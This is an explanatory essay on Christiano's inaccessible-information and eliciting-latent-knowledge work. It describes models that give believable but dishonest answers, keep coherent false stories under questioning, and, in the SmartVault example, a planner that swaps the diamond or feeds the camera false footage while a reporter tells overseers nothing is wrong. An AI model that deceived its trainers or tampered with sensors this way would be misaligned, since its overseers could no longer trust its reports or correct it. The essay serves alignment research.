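A model builds up inaccessible knowledge because it helps the model predict accessible facts. Scientific theories come about in the same way. Physicists infer that electrons exist from the behaviour of larger objects, and sometimes the only reason to believe a theory is that it has predicted well so far. Christiano wasn't worried about scientific hypotheses, because they are usually extremely simple. He was much more scared of intuition. Someone may have a strong sense that Alice doesn't like them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. When asked why, they may only be able to say that the feeling belongs to a large group of intuitions, built up over many years, that have mostly turned out right. Picking intuitions by how well they fit the data is already close to machine learning,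 and it may produce hypotheses that nobody understands.

Christiano expected people who can use only accessible facts to lose out, much like a company that bases every decision on trials of easily measured quantities while its code gets worse and its customers lose patience. An AI system could use all the information it has to pursue any accessible long-term goal, such as its total reward over the next 50 years. But people who want a good future need to know whether a plan would actually be good for them, and that fact may be inaccessible.

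### Answers that only look right

Suppose the developers now train the Alice model to answer questions about her thoughts. They can't compare its answers with the truth, but they can reward it for getting checkable facts right and for giving plausible, consistent answers about everything else. This is enough to distinguish an honest model from the original one, which neither describes Alice's thoughts nor makes up credible stories about them.

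The difficulty is that the developers calculate the score during training, which makes it accessible by definition, so a model that is good at predicting accessible facts can predict it. When someone asks whether Alice is happy, the model can work out which answer that person would find most believable, and give it. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. It may be much simpler than honesty, because it only replaces one question with another that the model can already answer, while an honest model needs new machinery to turn the information it has into an answer.

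A weak model that tried this strategy would often misjudge its trainers and score badly. Christiano thought that by the time a model reaches roughly human level, the strategy should score at least as well as honesty. When the trainers can check an answer, the model scores best by telling the truth, so they can't detect the strategy from its record on checkable questions.

Honest answers may even score worse than dishonest ones, because the truth sometimes looks wrong. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he does so every third day, and today is the third day. The trainers may be more convinced if the model's stated reason is that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold.

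A few misjudged answers can be enough for training to favour a model that gives believable answers over an honest one. As an invented example, suppose the trainers ask 1,000 questions, check 900 of the answers against reality and judge the other 100 by plausibility. An honest model gets the 900 right but gives five true answers that the trainers find implausible, so it scores 995. A model that also gets the 900 right but gives the most believable answer to the other 100 scores 1,000, and further training favours it. If the trainers never mark down a true answer, both models score 1,000, and the score does not determine which of them training produces.

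The same explainer raises this worry about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s Visible Thoughts Project, which planned to collect human-written explanations and use them to train an AI that runs text adventure games. Such an AI may learn to write explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they describe what led to its choices.

### Checking answers against one another

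A false story can be consistent, so a model can still lie when trainers penalise the kind of inconsistency that often gives human liars away. Suppose Alice is unhappy at work, has turned down a promotion because she plans to leave, and will be gone within six months. The trainers will find out whether she leaves, so the model has to predict that correctly. But it can still tell them that she is happy, that she turned down the promotion to have more time with her family, and that she will leave because her family is moving. These answers are as consistent with each other and with her departure as the true ones. The trainers can rule out this story with more questions, for instance by finding out whether the family moves, but a capable model that expects those questions will choose another story.

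Christiano argued that the result of any check the trainers can run is itself accessible, so anyone who has a good model of accessible information can turn it into a model that passes the check. He admitted that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, and that humans aren't very good at lying. A story that stays consistent across many questions is harder to find than a single believable answer. If the model answers each question separately, it also has to arrive at the same story every time. Consistency checks may therefore catch a weak model, but they don't reward a strong model more for telling the truth than for telling an equally coherent false story.

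He also considered using two models that can't communicate but have to agree on their answers, hoping that the truth would be the easiest thing for them to agree on. He thought this was pretty unlikely to work, because if both models are good at predicting what a human will believe, they can agree on that instead. He left open whether checks between versions of a model from different points in training might do better, especially combined with other ideas.

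### Other ways out

Christiano saw no obvious way forward, but he found enough plausible approaches to be excited about the problem. One approach assumes a jump between saying something because you believe it and saying it because it will earn a reward. If weak models are straightforward, trainers might keep later models straightforward by preventing the jump. Such approaches generally scared him because they seemed brittle. He was a bit more hopeful about using the model at one stage of training to help check its behaviour at the next. Even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might help detect the jump, but nobody had a concrete proposal for getting that understanding or using it in training.

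Another approach favors models that use less computation. The strategic model first works out what is true and then what to say, so a model that stops after the first step should need slightly less. But selecting for the least computation instead of the greatest simplicity would sacrifice competitiveness. A commenter also doubted that honesty would save much computation. An honest model has to decide which of many true statements to make, how precisely, and with what explanation and caveats, so it also has to work out what the trainer wants to hear.

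Trainers might also use models that don't understand how their own training works. Christiano was sceptical, because a smart model may not stay ignorant for long. He wanted strategic answers to fail because of random choices hidden from the model, or because the overseer was too capable for the model to simulate.

One commenter suggested starting with the hidden fact and generating the evidence from it. For example, a novelist might decide what a character is thinking and then write her dialogue. The Alice model reads the dialogue, and a second model learns to recover the character's thoughts from how the Alice model processes it. This gives the trainers correct answers to train on, but only for facts that someone can make up or arrange. The second model's accuracy about the real Alice again depends on how well its training transfers.

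### What amplification leaves out

Amplification gives the overseer more time, copies and experience, but none of these necessarily reveals what the Alice model has learned. Suppose the model has learned a pattern from millions of conversations which indicates that Alice is unhappy in her job. As with the pattern in the soil survey, H may not know any question that would reveal it. The next assistant learns from H's answers, so it wouldn't learn to report the pattern either.

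Christiano wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution to alignment on their own. He expected them to eventually run into knowledge that amplification never produces, and so never passes on to the distilled agents. He didn't think this weakness was specific to amplification, because he knew of no approach that made progress on the problem, at least in theory. He considered the problem a candidate for the hard core of alignment. Amplification was still by far the best concrete strategy he had, and he wanted people to begin scaling it up. But he saw a significant chance that a solution would need totally different ideas that would make most of amplification's details obsolete.

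Wei Dai asked whether Christiano had become more pessimistic. Christiano's earlier plan was to use amplification to build an AI that helps its users gain resources and influence and stay in control, while they take their time working out what they ultimately want. This was meant to avoid hard questions about the distant future. Christiano answered that he was no more pessimistic about amplification, or about alignment overall, and was trying to pin down the hard cases. The problem with the earlier plan is that even short-term advice depends on judging how good a situation actually is, and that judgement is inaccessible.

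Wei Dai also asked for examples of knowledge that amplification never produces. Christiano replied that, in a sense, the only piece of inaccessible information that matters is how far an action will put you in a good position to flourish. That depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating you or your surroundings. A model's assessment of these things may depend on internal features supported only by trial and error. Nobody can check such features directly or access them by transfer.

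Another commenter thought part of this might be easier, because you could measure how well placed people are by how well they could achieve a wide range of goals, including goals they don't have, such as painting houses blue. The commenter conceded that this quantity is inaccessible too. Christiano agreed that access to it would be progress, although it leaves out other things that matter, such as people's safety and their ability to deliberate well, and he asked how anyone would get that access.

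In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano was tentatively optimistic, but least so about opaque computations that just work. The features he described to Wei Dai are of that kind. In 2019 he still hoped that HCH could learn to interpret such computations, but a year later he expected amplification to miss some of what they contain. This was only partly a change of mind, because in 2019 he was looking for reasons to think that HCH could keep up with any computation, and in 2020 he was looking for cases in which it can't.

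### Flint on search and design

Two days after Christiano's post, Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restated the problem with an example from astronomy. In the example, people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are the most compact way to make such predictions. Nobody can read the laws off its weights, so people also train it to describe what is going on. Because they don't know the laws, they can reward descriptions only for being short and plausible, and a short, plausible description can have little to do with the truth.

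A commenter objected that ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without Newtonian mechanics, so the network might not have learned it either. A truthful report of what the network had learned would then describe some other method. The example is also easier than the cases that worried Christiano most. Newton's laws are simple enough to state and then test on falling stones, but an intuition drawn from millions of conversations may be too complicated to state.

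Flint attributes the difficulty to a method of engineering in which developers define a large space of possible policies, set up a procedure that evaluates any one of them, and search for a policy that the procedure rates highly. He finds this a very unusual way to make things, like running a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another only scores them. The method works well when a good solution is easier to recognise than to design, as with telling cats from dogs in pictures. But honesty is hard to recognise, because a procedure that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish an honest model from one that is merely convincing. Flint concludes that people need to look inside the model and check that it runs an honest algorithm. He reads Christiano's post as a general and compelling argument against relying on black-box search.

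Flint also objected to Christiano's description of MIRI's approach to the problem as despair plus the hope of finding "some other way to produce powerful AI". He pointed out that people already know another way. They design aeroplanes, microwaves and ball-point pens from first principles, and use search at most for components.

Christiano called Flint's account a great summary and agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope. But he thought that in AI, search was badly outperforming design, and there was no record of competitive designs to imitate. He was hopeful about design mainly because future designers may be AI systems, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power as search does. He saw his own job as preparing for the worst with search. If that looked hopeless enough, he would turn to design, and he hoped to have hard evidence by then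 that would persuade others to do the same.

The best objection to Flint came from a commenter who worked on an AI architecture with a legible, hand-written learning algorithm. Even if you understand every part of such a system when you switch it on, you may not understand what it learns from reading a book, because that is again the product of a search. The commenter reported that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem in that setting. Flint accepted that a well-designed system would probably use search internally, and claimed only that people should design its basic architecture.

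### Kosoy and Shah

Christiano answered Flint but did not reply in the comments to the other two main responses, by Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah. Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, reviewed the post and proposed her own definition, under which information is accessible when there is a straightforward way to set up training that gives the AI an incentive to communicate it reliably and accurately. Her definition requires the reliability that Christiano's second route lacks, but it also makes next month's forecast inaccessible unless someone has good reason to trust the transfer.

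Kosoy attributed the competitive disadvantage of amplification and debate to their reliance on proxies. Debate uses information about what would convince a human judge, and amplification that imitates people uses information about what a human would come up with after some amount of thought. Both are proxies for what people want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. An AI system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can use everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips. The aligned system is therefore at a disadvantage even if nothing goes wrong with the proxy. Kosoy added a danger that Christiano hadn't mentioned, that an unaligned part of a system effectively has access to information its users lack.

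On her reading, Christiano believed that a method for unlocking inaccessible information would solve the competitiveness problem. She thought safety and performance probably trade off inherently, so any such method would either reduce performance in some other way or open a new line of attack. She hoped instead for a long enough period in which people have deployed aligned superhuman systems and nobody has deployed unaligned ones, which people could use to set up defences. She gave no argument that the trade-off is unavoidable, but her plan has the advantage that aligned systems would not need to stay fully competitive forever.

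Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, thought the idea was important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thought of alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time. That approach already assumes a kind of transfer, because it relies on human reasoning staying sound far beyond what anyone has checked. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would inherit this property. The main risk would then be that a system applies sound reasoning to a goal that people don't share, which is the ordinary problem of getting an AI to try to do what its users want. Shah's argument works best for predictions about next year. It is less helpful with Alice, because reasoning soundly about her doesn't give a model a reason to tell anyone what she is thinking.

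## Honest answers against predicted human answers, 2020 to 2021

In July 2020, a month after *Inaccessible information*, Christiano was more optimistic. He proposed a method called learning the prior, which he thought might resolve the problem and would fit into amplification and debate instead of replacing them. In January 2021, Beth Barnes explained a simplified version, based on work she had done with him at OpenAI, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, and Christiano adopted the new name.

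Many different rules can fit the same training data but disagree about new cases. Which rule a neural network learns depends on its prior, meaning the rules it favours before it has seen any data. This prior is a by-product of how people train the network, and it may favour whichever rule the training algorithm finds most easily. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior". Imitative generalisation tries to replace the network's prior with people's judgements about which rules are more believable.

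### Finding the background knowledge

In Barnes's example, people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They know what dogs look like but not the names of the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and an unlabelled set, D*, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D may learn that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky, a rule that fits D perfectly but fails on D*.

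Imitative generalisation first searches for a text, z, that contains the background knowledge a person would need. People judge how plausible each candidate is before they look at the data, which gives Prior(z). They also judge how likely a label y is for a photograph x if they take z as true, which gives P(y|x, z). Because they can't do this for every candidate and photograph, the developers train models to predict both judgements. The search then looks for the z with the highest value of

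log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y|x, z),

where the sum covers the labelled photographs in D. Call the winner z*. People read z* and use it to label a random sample of D*. Finally, the developers train a model to imitate those people, and it labels the rest of D*.

Suppose D contains ten huskies on snow and ten greyhounds on grass. The logarithms are base 2, so a score ten points higher means a probability about a thousand times as high.

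| Candidate z | Human prior | Probability given to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is large, fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | −10.3 |
| A photograph with a white lower half shows a husky | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | −20.2 |
| A husky is small and short-haired | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | −76.4 |

The data rule out the third candidate but can't distinguish between the first two. The human prior favours the first, because people find it very hard to believe that a dog's breed depends on the ground it stands on. Someone who has read the first description will recognise a husky on grass.

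The result depends on the description being easy to use. If people who read "large, fluffy and wolf-like" gave the correct label a probability of only 0.6, the first candidate would score −24.7 and the snow rule would win. Barnes acknowledged that describing a breed in words is probably much harder than showing someone examples.

A commenter asked Christiano whether the method only moves the problem back a step, since the model that imitates people is also a neural network with a strange prior. He replied that the developers can collect as many human answers from D* as they want, so the network only has to handle the kind of question it was trained on. People do the difficult part, which is applying what they learned from D to D*.

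Another commenter imagined a model that trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, with a one in 10N chance that each answer is catastrophic. Such a model has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only guarantees good answers on average, and that rare failures need another remedy, such as adversarial training. But he said that without a method like this one, the trainers wouldn't even know which behaviour was good.

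### When z is too long to read

A few pages might be enough to describe dogs, but a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. Barnes found it even less clear how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. The method relies on people to judge how plausible z is and to apply it to photographs, and they can't do either if they can't read it.

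Christiano suggested that amplification or debate could supply these judgements. Two debaters could argue about what to predict for x if everything in z is true, quoting small parts of z, so the judge would never have to understand most of it. If z is too long even to write down, another model could produce any part of it on request. The whole method then depends on amplification or debate, which would have to do slightly more than before, because they must judge how plausible a body of claims is as well as answer questions. A commenter on Barnes's post doubted that anyone could calculate z's plausibility piece by piece, since its parts may interact in complicated ways. The reply was that people might only have to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible, though it wasn't clear how much this would help.

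Barnes also considered making z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might identify a group of artificial neurons that detects dogs' ears. A blind person could label the photographs by running the network and reading the notes. A purely verbal z would have to explain everything, even how to find an edge from individual pixels.

But the notes might be wrong. If someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", the labelled network will do just as well on D. The human prior is supposed to rule this out, because a person who saw the "husky detector" respond to snow, without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, would reject the note. This works if people can follow the connections. Barnes did not know what kind of notes would let someone understand a network well enough to access all of its knowledge.

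Christiano came to think that a competitive z would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network. In June 2021 he added that developers might sometimes need further networks to translate between a model's internal reasoning and human language. But developers have to train these networks too, and the networks may learn to give the translations people expect. So the method brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. The ELK report later raised a separate objection to it.

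### Two policies that fit the same labels

Christiano set out this difficulty in its simplest form in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021). Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. They train it on questions people can answer reliably and hope it will be just as honest about the rest. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger.

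Training could produce either of two policies:

- The intended policy translates the question into the AI's own model of the world, finds the answer there and reports it.
- The instrumental policy, which Christiano had named in 2020, uses the same model of the world to predict what answer a person would give, and gives that.

In the ELK report, the two policies became the direct translator and the human simulator.

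*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which Christiano had published in May, describes a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what Alice will do next. People supply the training labels by watching what she actually did. A small data set, with invented details, shows why these labels can't tell the two policies apart:

| Question | Truth | What a person would say | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
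|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Alice take the train home? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did Bob visit her? | No | No | No | No |
| Did she eat at home? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is someone blackmailing her? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The first three questions are in the training set, and both policies get them right. Only the fourth distinguishes them, and it can't be in the training set with the right label because the people writing the labels don't know about the blackmail.

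Mistaken labels are worse. In Christiano's example, someone counting the five chairs in a room misses one hidden behind another object and writes "four" as the label. The intended policy answers "five", which the training algorithm marks wrong, while the instrumental policy predicts the mistake and answers "four". Any advantage honesty has at the start is fixed, but the total penalty for honesty from such mistakes grows with the number of labels. If people keep adding data and making foreseeable mistakes, training will eventually select the instrumental policy.

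One commenter on the May post doubted that honest answers really differ from predicted human answers, because people set up the training and every "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano admitted that nobody had a precise general definition of answering honestly. But people can be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them is clearly different from answering honestly. If a model knows that an intruder entered a data centre and erased the surveillance logs, and it reports that no one entered, the answer is wrong in a way that matters. The commenter replied that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorised person". That is a good reason to ask more precise questions, but the report is false on either reading, because an intruder is an unauthorised person.

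### Which policy is simpler

If both policies fit the labels, the network's prior determines which one it learns. In Christiano's experience, many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected smart enough models to generalise as intended. The rule "answer as well as you can" sounds simpler than "imitate a person".

Christiano had already argued in 2020 that the instrumental policy may be much simpler, because an honest model needs extra machinery to put what it knows into words. In the May post he added that this machinery may need a long description, since natural language is full of detail that no short rule captures.

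He illustrated the gap with invented figures. Both policies need the same model of the world, which takes a trillion bits to describe. The intended policy takes another 10,000 bits, and the instrumental policy another 1,000. Under a prior that favours simplicity, each extra bit halves the probability, so the instrumental policy starts out 2^9,000 times as likely as the intended one.

Evan Hubinger was less certain about the gap. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (July 2021), which came out of work with Christiano, he pointed out that the instrumental policy can treat a question as a string of characters to show to an imagined person, while the intended policy has to understand it. But a model of the world that includes people should already contain a lot of information about language. If the intended policy can reuse that information, the gap might disappear,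 and Hubinger thought this very plausible.

He also described two cases in which it would not. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from it. If it represents how people reason in language, it probably represents their mistakes too, and the shortest way to reuse that representation copies the mistakes, so the "honest" policy would answer as a person would.

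Christiano noted in 2020 that a preference for less computation might slightly favour honesty, but his 2021 proposal didn't use this argument. He instead tried to remove the instrumental policy's advantage in simplicity while keeping computation under control.

### Training with two heads

The May post proposed training one network with two outputs, or heads, that share a model of the world. One head follows the intended policy and the other follows the instrumental policy. Two heads take more bits to describe than one, so it is not obvious why this should help. Adam Scherlis gives the clearest explanation in *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (January 2022).

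Scherlis imagines training as drawing a network at random and keeping it only if it fits the data. The two-head method draws the network in two stages. The first stage fixes the heads and part of the model of the world, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest. If the two heads then disagree on the training questions, the method redraws only the second stage until they agree.

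Call the first-stage choice a, the second-stage choice b, and the agreement condition G. Redrawing changes the probability of a network from p(a, b) to

p(a, b) / p(G|a).

The rarer agreement is for a given a, the more a benefits.

As a small example, suppose an instrumental head takes 2 bits to describe and an intended head takes 3. The second stage picks one of 16 possible descriptions of people, only one of which is right. If both heads follow the instrumental policy, they are identical, so they always agree and redrawing changes nothing. The probability of getting these heads and the right description is 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.

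If one head follows each policy, the first stage has a probability of 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32. The heads agree only if the people in the model use language correctly, because one head reports the facts and the other reports what those people would say. Suppose only two of the 16 descriptions have this property. The method redraws until it gets one of the two, so it gets the right one half of the time. The total probability is 1/32 × 1/2, which is again 1/64, so narrowing the choice of descriptions has made up for the low probability of the intended head.

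A reader of Scherlis's post compared this to a door. If a push is enough to open it, you can infer almost nothing about what the person who opened it was carrying, but if it has a complicated lock, that person must have had the right key.

With Christiano's figures, the first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits, which covers half the world model and both heads. The second would take N/2 bits, but the agreement condition reduces that by 10,000, so the total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental policy alone. This assumes that a random description of people is as unlikely to use language correctly as a random intended head.

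In principle, a simplicity prior could favor a model that achieves this saving without a special procedure, by specifying only the two heads and working out the rest of the network from the fact that they agree. But that model would have to solve a very hard search problem for every question. The two-head method does this search during training instead, and Christiano was fairly optimistic about finding an efficient way to do it.

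The calculation produces only a tie, which Christiano wanted to break by using two ways of labelling data. In the simple one, a person answers the question. In the complex one, people also consult camera footage, other witnesses and AI assistants, and they catch some of the simple labeller's mistakes. The two heads have to agree on a small data set without mistakes, and the first head also has to fit a larger data set that includes corrected mistakes. Predicting the simple labeller then no longer fits the data, while predicting the complex labeller still does but might take 2,000 bits. On these figures, and under assumptions Christiano called "somewhat-heroic", a network that combines the intended policy with a prediction of the simple labeller takes N + 1,000 bits, and one that uses both heads to predict the complex labeller takes N + 2,000.

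The training labels also have to be good enough that honest answers aren't penalized. Christiano did not think they had to be perfect. If the model hasn't noticed the hidden chair either, a label with the wrong count does no harm, because both policies say "four". He had no complete plan for getting good enough labels, but he suggested having people compare pairs of answers and using only comparisons in which one answer was clearly worse. The model could also help by explaining how the labeller might have gone wrong.

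### Why the proposal failed

Christiano wrote in June that he didn't think he had succeeded, but he was still reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with the problems he had identified. Hubinger explained in detail what was wrong in a July post. He treated the problem as a game in which a defender proposes a training method and an attacker looks for an unintended network that the method would favour.

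Redrawing favors any condition that is short to describe and hard to meet. Agreement between an honest head and an imitating one is one example. The first stage of an instrumental network can impose another, such as logical consistency in the model of the world. In the small example above, suppose this condition takes 1 bit to describe and only two of the 16 descriptions meet it, including the right one. The instrumental network's probability is then 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16, which is four times that of the honest network.

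The defender can add the consistency condition to the honest network as well, but it may rule out many of the same descriptions as the condition that the heads agree. If consistency already forces the people in the model to use language sensibly, requiring agreement rules out few additional descriptions, and the description length it saves no longer makes up for the length the intended head adds.

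Hubinger thought a third condition was probably the most damaging. The first stage can require the model of the world to predict one part of each training video from the rest. This requirement takes very few bits to state, because the method already supplies the videos, but almost every wrong model fails it. To meet it, a model may already have to get most of natural language right, in which case agreement between the heads saves almost no bits.

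He tried to repair this by checking the heads on every possible input instead of on the training data. But people don't understand every possible situation, so the heads should only have to agree where a person would know the answer. The network then needs a test for whether the person in its model understands the question. It can meet the agreement requirement by modelling a person who understands nothing, since the heads then never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it basically fatal to the repaired version, which fails because it no longer uses the data set. He still saw possible ways forward, such as checking agreement only on basic facts, if someone could define these without referring to what people understand.

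There were also problems that the proposal was never meant to solve. Christiano commented on Hubinger's post that there were many "bigger fish to fry" that were very likely to sink this whole family of approaches. One candidate is the subject of *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, which he had published on 13 June. The AI and the people training it may describe the world in quite different terms. To see what this does to training, he defined an idealised human who reasons perfectly from what is visible:

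HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s|O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the human observes, and O(s) is what the human would observe if events followed the course s. The human works out how likely each course of events is, given the observations, and uses those probabilities to answer q. If ω shows a cat near an open door and then an empty patch of floor, the answer might be that the cat has probably just left.

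An AI could learn to do the same by converting what it knows into what a person would observe, and then reasoning as the idealised human does. Shah explains in a summary in the comments on the *naive alignment strategy* post that this loses whatever the AI understands that human concepts or observations don't capture. His example is a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object. Removing errors from the labels doesn't help, because the idealised human makes no errors of reasoning and is still wrong about the hand.

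Scherlis reports that Christiano still thought understanding the two-head idea would probably be useful to people working on ELK. Scherlis also says that a similar algorithm appears in the ELK report.

### A proposed test of honesty

These arguments all concerned imaginary networks, but by early July 2021 Christiano had proposed an experiment on real ones in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The experiment would train a language model such as GPT-3, which has learned to predict text in English and French, to answer questions in English about French sentences. Predicting French well requires a lot of knowledge of the language, and the experiment would test whether the model reports that knowledge on subjects where nobody has corrected its answers.

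The experimenters divide the questions into a few kinds, such as grammar, definitions and tone. They pretend that they can look up grammar and definitions but cannot check claims about tone. They train the model to answer the first two kinds accurately. On tone, they only penalise answers that are obviously the wrong kind of answer, such as a translation of the word for "angry" when the question is whether the writer is angry or sad.

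| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone. Christiano recommended comparing the model with a second one trained on tone, the held-out subject. Suppose the second model gets 90% of the tone questions right. If the first gets 88%, honesty has generalised. If it gets 55%, and its wrong answers sound just as convincing to someone who knows no French, it has learned to produce plausible answers instead of honest ones.

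He wanted only three to five kinds of question, although machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand. The situation he ultimately cared about has only a few big steps in difficulty: questions people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions people get right only after very thorough analysis, and questions people never get right. A model trained on the first three kinds has to stay honest on the fourth.

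Christiano thought that if the model bluffed, the result would seriously challenge the most optimistic views about alignment, and that if it stayed honest, the result should eventually make pessimists more optimistic. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, and expected the experiment to fail without the training for plausibility. He didn't expect GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary cause. A success would be weaker evidence than it looked, because GPT-3's training text contains many honest explanations of French. He thought a better test would be a model that had never read anything about a game such as StarCraft, but played it and explained what was happening.

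In the comments on the proposal, a sceptic put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, expecting training for plausibility to produce plausible answers that were only somewhat more accurate. Christiano replied that each additional check rules out more ways of answering badly, and that a model needs to understand a great deal about what people mean to stay coherent under any questioning. Telling the truth might then be the easiest way to pass the checks. The sceptic objected that a model could be coherent and still arbitrarily inaccurate. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation, but not against amplification.

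Christiano knew of nobody planning to run the experiment. The sceptic cited many failures by researchers who had "sort of" tried to train for plausible answers, but agreed that nobody had really tried to make it work and that one project to test it properly would be valuable.

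## Eliciting latent knowledge, stated in December 2021

By the summer of 2021, Christiano's best idea for making training favour honest answers over predictions of what a human would answer had failed. On 14 December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented this difficulty as an open problem. It illustrated the problem with an imaginary building that guards a diamond, and set out rules for deciding when a proposed solution has failed.

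### The vault

The building, called the SmartVault, is full of sensors and of devices that can work together to stop even very sophisticated robberies. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system operates them.

The system centres on a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate how good the forecast footage looks, and the developers train another model to predict their ratings. A planner then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast footage has the highest predicted rating.

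The planner can choose actions that nobody understands. This lets the system stop robberies that its owner could not, but it also lets the planner swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast footage for such a plan looks as good as footage of a safe diamond. If deceiving the camera produces good footage more reliably than protecting the diamond does, the planner will deceive the camera.

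The owner could install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors, and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. Sending a guard to look inside may not help either, because in the worst case the vault incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody can follow, but if such systems work very well, someone will probably build them anyway.

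"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor what it knows instead. The predictor has to account for any tampering with the camera to forecast the footage correctly. If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

### The reporter

You can think of the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning that into footage. The reporter is a second output attached to the inference step. It takes a question and the predictor's internal state, and outputs an answer in ordinary language.

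The baseline strategy, which Christiano had called naive in June, is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently. The developers have a weak AI operate the vault, so people can tell what happened from its actions and the footage. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these cases will also be honest when a much more capable AI operates the vault. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that understanding into words.

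To find out whether the baseline could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" had to specify how the predictor works internally and how the people labelling the data reach their answers.

### Two Bayes nets

They assumed that both use a Bayes net, a diagram of how facts depend on one another. Each node is a variable, such as whether a door is locked, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables determine how likely every combination of values is. Inference means calculating probabilities for some variables after observing others.

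To predict the later footage, the predictor infers the values of all its other variables from the earlier footage and the planned actions. The people who label the data infer the values of their own variables from the actions and all the footage, then use those values to answer. The two nets may contain different variables.

In a small invented example, a person thinks about the vault in terms of four variables: the action, whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the camera is showing the room, and the footage. The predictor has five variables: the action, the material on the pedestal, the contents of one block of the camera's memory, the source of the camera's signal, and the footage. The person has no variable for the memory block.

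The direct translator reads the predictor's variable for the material on the pedestal and reports that the diamond is there if the value is "carbon crystal". The human simulator takes only the action and the forecast footage from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Action | Material on the pedestal | Source of signal | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
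|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: lock the door | Carbon crystal | Lens | Diamond | There | There |
| Training: open the door to a thief | Air | Lens | Bare pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| Training: open the door to a thief and play yesterday's recording | Air | Recording | Diamond, yesterday's date | Gone | Gone |
| After training: 4,000 commands that nobody can follow | Air | Recording | Diamond, today's date | Gone | There |

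In the first three rows, the person understands the action and gives the right answer, so both reporters get a perfect score. In the last row, the commands have corrupted the memory block, and the camera is playing a recording with a false date. Suppose the person thinks that commands they can't follow let a thief take the diamond 10% of the time, and that the commands also have a 1% chance of making the camera show a perfect false picture, whether or not the diamond is stolen. There is then a 90% chance that the diamond is there and the footage is clean, and a 0.1% chance that the diamond is gone but the footage is still clean. After seeing clean footage, the person should be about 99.9% sure that the diamond is there (90/90.1). The human simulator does the same calculation and reports that the diamond is there.

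The human simulator reasons correctly from the footage and still gets the wrong answer, like the idealised human in Christiano's June post on mismatched world models. If training produces this reporter, the planner will again favour any tampering that would fool a person, because the reporter will report that nothing is wrong.

Mistakes in the labels would make the human simulator more likely, as Christiano had argued with the example of the hidden chair. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors mostly set such mistakes aside because they saw many promising ways to reduce them, whereas even perfect labels do not favour one reporter over the other. They also expected that any method that favours honesty when the labels are perfect would still work with a few errors.

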